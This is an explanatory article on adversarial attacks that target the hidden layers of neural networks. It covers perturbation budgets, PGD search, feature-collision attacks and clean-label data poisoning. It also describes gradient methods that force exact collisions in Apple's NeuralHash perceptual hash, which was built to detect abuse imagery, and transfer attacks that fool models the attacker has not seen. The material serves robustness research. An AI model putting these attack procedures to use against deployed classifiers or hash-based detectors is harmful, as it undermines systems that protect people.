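# Adversarial Attacks on the Hidden Layers of Neural Networks Under a Fixed Perturbation Budget

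## What is attacked, and what an equal budget means

An adversarial attack is a small change chosen to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In the standard case, the attacker alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier (a network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) mislabels it. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make, measured by a stated norm in a stated space. Without a budget, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog.

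A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and the lists between the input and the answer are the hidden activations. Ordinary attacks change the input to alter the answer. Other attacks target the hidden activations or change them directly, and these can look very effective. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found that the hidden layers of image classifiers trained to resist input attacks were "highly susceptible" to small perturbations. The seriousness of this weakness depends on what counts as small. A change of 3 per cent of a pixel's range from black to white has an obvious meaning, but hidden activations have no such reference scale because their units depend on how the network was trained.

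### Three attacks on one network

Cutting the network after some layer k splits it into f, which covers everything from the input up to layer k, and g, which covers everything after it. The output on an input x is then g(f(x)). f(x) must include everything that g takes as input, including any numbers that connections carry around layer k. In a language model, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), f(x) means the activations at every token position. A loss L measures how wrong the output is for the true label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y.

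An input-space attack changes the input by δ and solves

maximise L(g(f(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A feature-targeted attack searches the same set of inputs, but its objective is computed from the activations at layer k. The attacker can push the activations away from where they started, by maximising ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, or pull them towards those of some other input t, by minimising ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖. A directional version first runs an ordinary attack, records the direction v in which the activations moved, and then maximises v · (f(x + δ) − f(x)). *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work on this version. In all three cases the budget limits only the change to the pixels, and the activations may move as far as that change can push them.

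An activation attack leaves x alone and adds a perturbation η to the activations themselves:

maximise L(g(f(x) + η), y) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the input-space and activation problems that differ only in where the perturbation enters. The shared notation is a little misleading, because ε limits changes to pixels in the first formula and changes to activations in the second.

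Two norms are enough for nearly every case. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A common ℓ∞ budget for such images, 8/255, lets each number move by about 0.031. If they all move that far, the ℓ2 length of the change is 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would allow the same change, but it would also allow turning one pixel from pure black to pure white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. So even within a single space, "equal budget" is ambiguous unless the norm is stated.

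The attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attacker knows the network's design and parameters and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then tries it on a victim model without access to the victim's internals. Input-space and feature-targeted attacks produce an altered input, which anyone can submit to any model that accepts it. An activation attack produces a vector in one network's hidden space, and to use it the attacker must be able to write into that network while it runs. Casper and colleagues perturb activations during training, but they say explicitly that their concern is not an attacker with this access. They hope to make the model more robust to other failures.

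### How the standard search works

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search for a solution to any of these problems. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. For an input-space attack under an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. Pick a random δ inside the budget.
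2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ: for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number rises.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project. Any entry of δ that has gone past ε or −ε goes back to that limit, and any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back into it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point and keep the best result.

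Under an ℓ2 budget, each step has a fixed length and follows the direction of the gradient itself. If δ grows longer than ε, projection scales it back to length ε. An activation attack replaces δ with η and backpropagates the gradient only to layer k. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) use modest settings of 50 steps of size ε/4 and five restarts.

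PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the ball, because the loss has many local maxima as a function of δ and the search climbs toward one near its starting point. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), restarting it 100,000 times for each image. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that an isolated point with a far higher loss might exist and be missed by all those restarts. That risk is reasonable to accept for a classifier's output loss, but less so when the attack is looking for a point that is isolated by nature.

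An exact collision is a pair of different inputs x and x′ with f(x) = f(x′). Since g then receives identical activations, all later layers and the output are identical too. An approximate collision is a pair whose activations differ by less than a stated tolerance τ. If g can stretch distances by at most a factor K (its Lipschitz constant), the outputs differ by less than Kτ, so a small τ guarantees little when K is very large. The feature-targeted attack that imitates another input is in effect a search for a collision, and its objective reaches zero only when it finds an exact one. If PGD stops at 0.003, an exact collision may lie nearby, or none may exist anywhere in the ball. Exact methods can settle the question. Algebra can construct a pair, for example from a layer's null space (the directions its matrix maps to zero), while a complete search or a proof can show that none exists. A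 map with no collisions is called injective.

### A perfect output attack cannot lose to a hidden-layer loss

To compare the input-space attack with the feature-targeted one, fix an image x, an input ball and a wrong label t that the attacker wants. Define the margin m(δ) as the network's score for t minus its highest score for any other label. The attack succeeds exactly when m(δ) > 0.

An output attack with a perfect optimiser finds δ*, the point in the ball where m is largest. Any perturbation δ′ produced by a feature-targeted attack, whatever its objective, lies in the same ball, so m(δ*) ≥ m(δ′). If δ′ succeeds, then m(δ′) > 0, so m(δ*) > 0 and the output attack succeeds too. This holds for each image, so the output attack's success rate over any collection of images is at least as high as the feature-targeted attack's. For an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, the same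 proof works with m defined as the highest score among the wrong labels minus the true label's score.

The argument is close to a tautology, but it rules out a natural misreading of the results. When a feature-targeted attack beats an output attack on the same model, with the same ball and the same wrong label, it has found adversarial inputs that were already in the ball, and targeting the hidden layer has not added any new ones.

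The output objective has to rank every success above every failure. The margin does this, but cross-entropy can rank a failure above a success, so an attacker who optimises it perfectly may still miss a perturbation that works. With three labels, for example, one perturbation might give the wanted label probability 0.45 and a rival 0.50, and so fail. Another might give the wanted label 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each, and so succeed. Cross-entropy ranks the first perturbation higher because it depends only on the wanted label's probability.

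A feature-targeted attack can also do better because its objective is easier to optimise. Li and colleagues give the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's scores as p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 at the true label and 0 elsewhere. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, every entry of p − y is almost zero, and in ordinary computer arithmetic they can all round to exactly zero. When they do, PGD has no gradient to follow. A loss on a hidden layer is not computed from those probabilities, so it avoids this problem. However, the squared distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² has zero gradient at δ = 0, so an attack that maximises it cannot make progress without a random start.

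Kumari and colleagues made an early measurement with their Latent Attack, which finds a damaging activation perturbation and then looks for an input that approximately reproduces it. On MNIST, the attack cut a robustly trained classifier's accuracy to 90.78 per cent, against 92.52 per cent for PGD with 100 steps. PGD therefore missed an adversarial example for at least 1.7 per cent of the images. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks were about equal, with accuracy at 47.46 per cent under the Latent Attack and 47.41 per cent under PGD with ten steps. These gaps are about the size one would expect from imperfect search.

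A feature-targeted attack can also do better when the attacker has a different goal. The proof compares margins on one network. An attacker who wants to fool a second, unseen network is maximising a different function, so the best δ for the substitute may work poorly on the victim. An attacker who wants two inputs to share their activations, regardless of the label, is also maximising a different function.

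### Activations that inputs can and cannot produce

The proof does not carry over to activation attacks, because those search a different set. The reachable set contains all the activations f(x + δ) that a permitted δ can produce. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, define this set for a network's final layer, and the same definition applies to any layer k. Within the reachable set, an activation attack is equivalent to an input-space attack, because each activation in it comes from a permitted input. Any difference between the two attacks comes from the mismatch between the reachable set and the ball ‖η‖ ≤ ε around f(x).

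The ball may contain states that no permitted input produces, and it may leave out states that a permitted input does produce. The unreachable part of the ball is often very large. For example, a first layer that turns a 32 by 32 colour image into 64 feature maps of the same size has 65,536 activations, all computed from 3,072 numbers. The reachable states therefore form a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions in a 65,536-dimensional space. The ball extends in all 65,536 dimensions, so almost all of it lies off that surface.

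Casper and colleagues acknowledge that activation attacks can produce activations that no input can, and they treat this as an advantage. They call activation attacks a relaxation of input attacks, meaning an easier problem that includes all the original solutions, so a model that survives activation attacks should also survive input attacks. This holds only if the ball is large enough to contain every activation an input attack can reach, and a small ball may not be. They also clip each perturbed activation to the range of values seen in the current batch of data, which rules out extreme values but can still leave activations that no input can produce.

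Wong and Kolter need a true relaxation because the reachable set of a network with several layers is not convex and is hard to search exactly. They therefore surround it with a larger convex region that is easy to search. If no point in the larger region changes the label, no permitted input does either, and the image is provably safe. If some point does change the label, the result is inconclusive, because that point may not correspond to any input. They note that loose bounds give the adversary too much "freedom" to craft such activations. Similarly, if an activation attack uses a ball that contains the reachable set, its failure after a complete search would be evidence about inputs, but its success would not.

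In language models the reachable set is even sparser. Prompts are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many up to any fixed length, and the states they produce are isolated points. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at every token position to change the model's behaviour. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions about the network and its random starting parameters, the steered activations almost surely do not match those of any prompt. The proof treats the squared distance between a steered state and a prompt's state as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and not zero everywhere, so the parameters where it equals zero have probability zero. Even a vector chosen to reproduce another prompt's state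 at one position almost surely fails to do so at the next.

The theorem concerns exact matches, which are unlikely when the target is a set of scattered points. It does not establish how far away the nearest prompt is, or whether some prompt leads to the same output through a different hidden state. Experiments on three open models give partial evidence about this distance. An algorithm that recovers prompts from their activations found no match for the steered activations, with distances well above zero.

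### The same ε in two spaces

Using the same ε for both attacks can be badly misleading, as a network with two inputs and two hidden units shows. Its first layer multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1, so f(x) = Wx with W = diag(10, 0.1). A readout w produces the output w · f(x). Both attacks have an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

The input attack changes the output by w · Wδ = (Wᵀw) · δ. A dot product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors point the same way (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so this change is at most 0.1 × ‖Wᵀw‖. Stevinson and colleagues derive the same optimum for a two-layer linear network. The activation attack changes the output by w · η, which is at most 0.1 × ‖w‖. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives that formula for any linear readout.

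For the same budget and first layer, changing the readout can reverse which attack moves the output more. With the readout (1, 1), Wᵀw is (10, 0.1). The input attack moves the output by 1.00 and the activation attack moves it by 0.14, so the hidden layer looks seven times more robust than the input. With the readout (0, 1), the input attack moves the output by 0.01 and the activation attack moves it by 0.10, so the hidden layer looks ten times less robust.

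The reversal occurs because the two balls allow different changes to the hidden layer. The input ball is a disc of radius 0.1, which the first layer turns into an ellipse that reaches 1.0 along the first hidden direction and only 0.01 along the second. The activation ball is a disc of radius 0.1 with the same center as the ellipse. With the readout (0, 1), the best activation attack is η = (0, 0.1). To produce it through the input, the attacker would have to change the second input by 1.0, ten times the budget. Changing the activation ball's radius cannot make the two shapes match. The disc covers the ellipse only if its radius is at least 1.0, and fits inside only if its radius is at most 0.01. At any radius in between, each shape contains points outside the other.

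Real layers, like the one in the example, stretch some directions and shrink others. The problem is worse because the amount of stretching may have nothing to do with what the network computes.

Many networks apply a ReLU after each layer, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact to criticize a popular measure of how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights. Multiplying the weights of one layer by c and dividing the weights of the next layer by c leaves the network's function unchanged, but can give the sensitivity measure almost any value. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) gives the version with bias terms, the constants added in each layer, in which the first layer's biases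 are also multiplied by c.

The trick applies to activation attacks. After the rescaling, the hidden activations are c·f(x), and the rest of the network first divides by c. Adding η therefore has the effect that η/c had in the original network. At c = 100, an activation attack with ε = 0.1 has the same effect as one with ε = 0.001 had before. The two networks give the same output for every input, so every input-space attack affects both equally. Someone could therefore make the hidden layer look fragile or robust by choosing which network to publish. Batch normalisation, which resets activations to a standard scale, makes this even easier, because the layer before it can be scaled up or down with no compensation afterwards.

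Approximate collisions have the same problem. Dividing a layer's activations by 100 reduces a distance of 0.5 to 0.005, so a pair that was outside the tolerance can now fall within it. Rescaling doesn't affect exact collisions, because the distance between their activations remains zero.

Training can exploit this freedom without anyone intending it. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) trains language networks against perturbed word embeddings (the vectors that represent words). It warns that a model could make bounded perturbations insignificant by learning embeddings with very large norms, so it normalises the embeddings. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) also normalises them, and makes ε depend on the dimension of the whole input because sentences vary in length.

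### Ways to make budgets comparable

The simplest fix is to use a relative budget, which divides the size of η by the size of the activation it is added to. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) sets ε for each word in proportion to the length of that word's embedding. Rescaling the whole layer by a single factor c leaves a relative budget unchanged, since η and f(x) grow together. Rescaling each neuron by its own factor can still change it, and ReLU permits this too because it acts on each neuron separately. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that normalises each neuron, because neurons differ in their spread of values. They saw no clear difference in results, and listed as a limitation that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose "in a principled way".

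Another approach bases the radius on the reachable set. Kumari and colleagues run an input attack, measure how far it shifts the activations at each layer, average over the test images, and set that layer's ε in proportion. This ties the hidden budget to the input budget, but it uses only the length of the shifts, so the ball still includes shifts of the same length in directions that no input attack could produce.

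The toy network shows how much each repair achieves. At the input x = (1, 1), a change of 0.1 is 7.1 per cent of the input's length, so the relative budget allows the activations to change by the same percentage.

| Largest change in the output | Readout (1, 1) | Readout (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input attack, ε = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Activation attack, ε = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Activation attack, same relative budget | 1.00 | 0.71 |
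| Activation attack, radius equal to the input attack's shift | 1.41 | 0.01 |

The relative budget makes the two attacks equally strong for one readout, but makes the activation attack 71 times too strong for the other. This happens because the large first activation dominates the length of f(x), while the attacker uses the whole budget on the small second one. Matching the shift works far better here, with an error of at most 41 per cent. A layer with thousands of activations has many more wrong directions in which to use a budget than this two-dimensional example.

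The strict solution is to allow only activations that some input within the budget can produce. Li and colleagues note that amplifying a harmful hidden perturbation may put it beyond the reach of any such input, and their method searches over inputs throughout. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) works in the latent space of an image generator, a compressed code from which a decoder network rebuilds the picture. Clipping the code has "no principled correspondence" to an ℓ∞ limit on pixels, so the method decodes first and penalises the amount by which each pixel's change exceeds ε. The penalty is soft, so small violations can remain. Enforcing such a limit strictly makes the budgets equal, but it also turns the activation attack back into an input-space attack.

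A budget can also count the dimensions an attacker controls, because an attacker who may alter 10 activations has less freedom than one who may alter 10,000, even when both perturbations have the same norm. Counting the bits under the attacker's control instead gives tokens and activations a common unit.

The last method keeps ε unchanged and adds a control, a random perturbation of the same size in the same space. If random noise does equal damage, ε is so large that the result has little to do with adversarial choice. Casper and colleagues train one set of models under random perturbations with the same norm as their adversarial ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which compares networks that serve as models of the brain, uses equal-sized noise as a control. In a separate test, it sets a target effect and raises ε until the attack achieves it.

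Comparing attacks with random noise can mislead when layers differ in width, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given one. Gupta and colleagues calculate that the mean size of an attack's effect on a randomly rotated copy of a network is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the original, where H is the number of dimensions. The same formula gives the average effect of random noise on a linear readout relative to the best ℓ2 attack. The best attack has about 70 times the effect of average noise for the 3,072 numbers of a small image, and about 320 times for a layer with 65,536 activations. Both figures assume a purely linear network, and neither depends on ε or the weights. So if an activation attack has 300 times the effect of noise and an input attack has only 70 times, the difference in width may explain the whole gap.

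## Making one image imitate another inside the network

Early adversarial attacks on image classifiers were designed to produce a wrong label. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016, first posted in November 2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues went further by trying to make a classifier's hidden activations for one photograph resemble those for a completely different one, while changing the photograph too little for people to notice. In one of their examples, an altered picture of a car produces almost the same activations as a picture of a dog.

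The idea had a precursor before deep networks were widely used. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites work by Tatu and others, who altered arbitrary pairs of images so that their descriptions under SIFT, a hand-designed method of describing image patches, were nearly identical. Attackers now use the same objective against vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The classifiers in the 2015 experiments are long obsolete, but the measurements are still a good introduction to what "matching" a hidden layer can mean.

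### The feature adversary

Sabour and colleagues call the picture they alter the source and the picture it should imitate the guide. With the source as x and the guide as t, theirs is the feature-targeted attack that imitates another input:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ < ε.

They measure ε on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Most experiments use ε = 10, about 4 per cent of that range, and the full set runs from 5 to 25. They needed the larger values mainly for layers near the input. The noise becomes visible at higher budgets, but they found no natural image in which a viewer could make out the guide.

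They used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients to choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The final B stands for "bounds", because the method keeps each variable inside its own interval. An ℓ∞ budget requires nothing more, so L-BFGS-B solves the same constrained problem as PGD with a different step rule.

Most of the measurements come from CaffeNet, a close variant of the 2012 classifier AlexNet. It takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and its last hidden layer, FC7, has 4,096 activations. Sabour and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN-S, all trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They attacked two more copies of AlexNet trained wholly or partly on photographs of places.

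The objective contains no labels, but optimizing it still changed the networks' predicted labels. On 100 random pairs, with FC7 as the matched layer and ε = 10, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never the source's. The other networks gave the guide's label 97 to 100 times. These rates are high, but a perfect attack on the output under the same perturbation limit would do at least as well.

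The activations differ more clearly from those that an output attack produces. Sabour and colleagues counted the units that were active for both the original and the altered image, as a share of the units active for either. At FC7 the overlap was 12 per cent for feature adversaries and 39 per cent for images from an earlier attack that targets the label. At the first layer it was 78 and 94 per cent, respectively. Some of the gap may reflect larger perturbations, because the label attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while the feature attack may use everything ε allows.

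### How close the imitation gets

The main measure is the remaining distance, which is the distance between the altered image and the guide at layer k divided by the distance between the untouched source and the guide at that layer. A value of 1 means no progress, and 0 means an exact collision. If the value is below 0.5, the altered image must be closer to the guide than to its own source at that layer. Rescaling the whole layer doesn't change this ratio, just as it doesn't change a relative budget.

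These are the averages for CaffeNet. Conv2 is its second convolutional layer, and Norm2 is a smaller, normalised version of Conv2's output.

| Layer | Activations | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 | ε = 20 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Norm2 | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

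How close the attack gets to the guide depends heavily on the layer's depth. At FC7 the smallest budget already removes two thirds of the distance, while at Conv2 five times that budget removes only a little over half. Layer size is a poor predictor of this difference, even though FC7 has fewer activations to match. Norm2 has less than a quarter as many activations as Conv2 and is just as hard to match, and the attack gets closer to the guide at the third convolutional layer than at Norm2, although the third layer is larger. A more likely reason is that each Conv2 activation depends on a small patch of the image, and changes of ten levels within that patch can move it only by a limited amount. An FC7 activation depends on the whole image, through many layers that can amplify small changes.

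Whether a ratio of 0.12 is small depends on how tightly the activations of natural images cluster. Sabour and colleagues therefore compared it with distances between natural images at FC7. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. At ε = 10, only 8 per cent of altered images were closer to their source than the average distance between two images of the source's class.

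They also ranked each image by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours in the training set, compared with all training images of its class. If the altered image and the guide have similar ranks, they lie in similarly crowded regions. The median difference in rank was about 6 percentage points on CaffeNet and about 2 on GoogLeNet, although the largest difference among CaffeNet's 100 pairs was 65. The altered image and the guide shared all three nearest neighbours in 71 per cent of CaffeNet pairs and at least two in 95 per cent.

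Further tests found that a simple statistical model of the guide's neighbourhood fits the altered images' activations well, so they look natural. This partly follows from the attack's success, since any point close enough to the guide will fit in among the guide's neighbours, but it is still a problem for defences that look for unusual activations. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) proposes a classifier that compares an input's hidden activations with those of its training images, and tests it on feature adversaries.

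Sabour and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. In one, they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and optimised against that. The remaining distance never fell below about 0.8, so the attack depends on following the network's curvature as the image changes. In the other, they attacked CaffeNet with random, untrained weights. With random orthogonal weights, the remaining distance at FC7 with ε = 10 was 0.12, the same as for the trained network, and with ordinary random weights it was 0.26. Much of the vulnerability therefore seems to come from the architecture, regardless of what the network has learned.

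On low-resolution images and handwritten digits, the attack sometimes worked only with a larger budget, which left traces of the guide visible. On a CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, it often failed to match FC7 but easily matched the class scores one layer later. The claim that almost any image can imitate any other therefore holds for large natural photographs and general-purpose classifiers.

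### Approximate matches and the choice of tolerance

Some matches were not exact. None of the averages in the table is zero, and in five of the 100 CaffeNet pairs the network gave the altered image neither the source's label nor the guide's. An exact match at FC7 would have given it the guide's label.

Whether the other results count as collisions depends on the tolerance, meaning the largest remaining distance we accept. With a tolerance of 0.6, the average attack succeeds at all three layers once ε reaches 15. With a tolerance of 0.1, it succeeds only at FC7, again from ε = 15. With a tolerance of 0.01, it succeeds at no layer or ε in the table.

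The search may stop short of zero because the guide's activations lie outside the reachable set or because the optimiser missed a match. At Conv2 the distance keeps falling as ε grows, which suggests that the budget is the main limit. Conv2 also has more activations than the image has numbers, so the guide may be the only image that produces its exact activations there. At FC7 the distance levels off at around 0.05. An exact match there has to satisfy only 4,096 conditions with 154,587 adjustable numbers, which suggests that many images match the guide exactly, but there may be none within 25 levels of the source. Li and others constructed exact collisions algebraically in 2019.

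A tolerance is easier to justify when it comes from the data. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) stopped their search once two images were less than 3 units apart in the last hidden layer, because 3 was the smallest distance between any two of their training images. They called the result a "feature collision", a phrase now common in work on data poisoning, where it means something different from a collision in a fixed network.

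In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training set. Shafahi and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog until its features nearly matched those of one particular fish photograph, then added it to the training data with its correct label, "dog". When the victim retrained the last layer on this data, the boundary between the classes moved to put the altered dog on the dog side. The fish photograph, which was never altered, ended up on that side too and was classified as a dog. The matching step is much like the one in Sabour and colleagues' attack, but the misclassification comes from retraining, and the two images' features need only be close enough to fall on the same side of a boundary.

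### Exact matches on a short code

Some systems compare images by a short binary code, and there gradient search does find images whose codes match exactly. A perceptual hash is a code designed so that resized or compressed copies of a picture get the same or nearly the same code. It lets a company check pictures against a list of known ones without storing the known pictures. In 2021, Apple announced a perceptual hash called NeuralHash to detect images of child sexual abuse uploaded to iCloud. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that Apple withdrew the plan after heavy criticism, but that NeuralHash is still on all its devices.

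NeuralHash resizes each picture to 360 by 360 pixels and passes it through a neural network that produces 128 features. It then multiplies the features by a fixed matrix to get 96 scores and turns their signs into a 96-bit code, with 1 for a positive score and 0 for a negative one. If the sign step counts as a layer, two pictures with the same code collide exactly at that layer, even if their 128 features are far apart.

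Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported the first public collision on 18 August 2021. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then measured how often such attacks succeed. A small change in a score usually leaves its sign unchanged, so the signs give no useful gradient. The researchers therefore worked with the scores, using a loss that is zero when a score has the wanted sign and equals the score's absolute value otherwise. They added a penalty on visible change and stopped as soon as all 96 signs were right.

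They forced an exact match for 90.81 per cent of 10,000 photographs, after an average of 1,190 steps. The altered pictures stayed close to the originals, with an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.965, where 1 means identical. The attack had no hard pixel limit. The largest change to any pixel averaged about 40 of the 255 levels, four times Sabour and colleagues' usual budget, but the average ℓ2 distance corresponds to a typical change of only about 4 levels. The two experiments can't be ranked at an equal budget, because these changes were larger than Sabour and colleagues' budget in the ℓ∞ norm but could be smaller in the ℓ2 norm.

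The code is easier to match than the features because many feature vectors produce the same code. To match the guide's 128 features exactly, gradient search would have to reach a single point in a 128-dimensional space, and it usually gets close without reaching it. Matching the code only requires satisfying 96 inequalities, one for each bit. If the guide's score for a bit is 0.7, scores of 0.01 and 50 both give the same bit. The feature vectors that satisfy all 96 inequalities fill a region, and the search can stop anywhere inside it. The matrix also turns 128 features into 96 scores, so the features can move in at least 32 independent directions without changing any score.

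The attackers also made their task easier by choosing as each photograph's target the closest code from a set of 20,580 dog pictures. If codes were random strings, the closest would differ from the photograph's own code in fewer than 30 of the 96 bits, compared with 48 for a target chosen at random. An earlier study, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020), suggests that a close target is not essential. It paired images at random and forced exact matches on 256-bit codes in 94 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the hash. The pictures changed more, however, with an SSIM of only 0.61 to 0.66 for the hashes based on neural networks.

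Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also tried matching the hidden layers that come before the code. An exact match would carry over to the code even if the attacker did not know how the system turns features into bits. As with CaffeNet, the early layers were much harder to match. Attacks on them tended to turn the picture into the target, while attacks from about the seventh of nine chosen depths onward kept the original picture recognisable.

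Giving an image a particular code is also harder than just changing its code. When Struppek and colleagues tried only to change a photograph's NeuralHash code, they succeeded every time, in about five steps on average. The largest pixel change was about half of one brightness level, roughly 70 times smaller than in the collision attack.

Gradients matter a great deal for the harder goal of matching a target's code. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, tried to do this without them. They noticed that blending two pictures shifts the code gradually from one picture's code towards the other's, so they used a genetic algorithm to search for a blend of 250 pictures that would have the target's code. The best blends agreed with the target on far more bits than expected by chance, but none matched it exactly. The search ran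 for only 50 rounds of 20 candidates, so a longer one might do better.

Some collisions occur without an attack. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on unaltered photographs of faces and found several pairs of different-looking pictures with identical codes after about 65,000 evaluations. An ideal 96-bit hash would require about 280 trillion. They describe these as the first exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, although Bhatia and Meng cite two 2021 searches of public images that had already found some. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also report near-collisions in PhotoDNA, Microsoft's 1,152-bit hash, where the number of evaluations needed depends on how close two codes must be to count as a match.

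Struppek and colleagues failed on 9 per cent of the photographs, but their search stopped after 10,000 steps, so a matching picture may still exist close to any of those originals. Ruling that out would take a proof. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues train perceptual hashes with the aim of making such proofs possible.

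## Distorting a middle layer to fool models the attacker has not seen

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an altered image on a substitute network, also called the source model, and submits it to a victim network the attacker has not seen. A perfect output attack is provably at least as effective as one that uses a hidden-layer loss, but the proof covers only a single network. A hidden-layer loss could therefore do better on the victim at an equal pixel budget, and in 2019 two groups found that it did. Their attacks change only the input, because changing the activations directly would produce no image to submit.

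### Enlarging an ordinary attack at one layer

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which strengthens the effect of an existing adversarial example on one hidden layer. ILA is a directional feature-targeted attack with two stages.

1. Run an ordinary output attack on the source model for ten steps to get an adversarial image x′. Record how it moved the activations at the chosen layer: v = f(x′) − f(x).
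2. Start again from the clean image x. For ten more steps, change the pixels to minimise the projection loss, −v · (f(x + δ) − f(x)), and clip δ to the same ε after every step.

The second stage uses neither the label nor the output. The projection loss generally has a usable gradient at δ = 0, unlike the squared distance from the clean activations, so the search doesn't need a random start.

The first attack has usually used its whole pixel budget, so ILA cannot enlarge the perturbation in pixel space without breaking the limit. That limit does not apply to the hidden layer, where two pixel changes of the same size can move the activations by very different amounts. Huang and colleagues observed that larger perturbations generally do more damage at any layer, but size alone is not enough, because random noise hardly fools any model. They therefore treat v as a hint about which direction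 is harmful, and accept some deviation from it to get a larger shift.

ILA scores a shift by its dot product with v, so a longer shift can score higher than one better aligned with v. A shift of length 10 exactly along v scores 10 times the length of v, while a shift of length 20 at 45 degrees to v scores 14.1 times the length of v. A second version of the loss scores length and direction separately, with an adjustable weight between them. It lowered the victim models' accuracy by only about one more percentage point, and the best weight differed from model to model.

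The attacker also has to choose a layer for ILA. If the attacker can't test every layer on the victim, Huang and colleagues offer a rule that uses only the source model. They run ILA once for each candidate layer and measure, at every layer of the network, how much larger the disturbance is than the one the first attack caused. They then pick the latest candidate for which the resulting curve has a peak. In ResNet18, this is the end of the third of its four groups of blocks. They derived the rule from the same four architectures on which they tested it, and its choice was close to the best on all of them. The largest gap was on GoogLeNet, where an earlier layer would have lowered a victim's accuracy by another 1.3 points when ILA followed the standard iterative attack.

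### Results on the source and on unseen models

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.015, just under 4/255. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. I-FGSM is essentially PGD without the random start, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step follows an accumulation of past gradients. Both ran for 20 steps when used alone and for ten when ILA followed, so the attacks with and without ILA had the same total number of steps and the same pixel budget.

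| Accuracy left, per cent | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, then ILA | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, then ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (source) | 3.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
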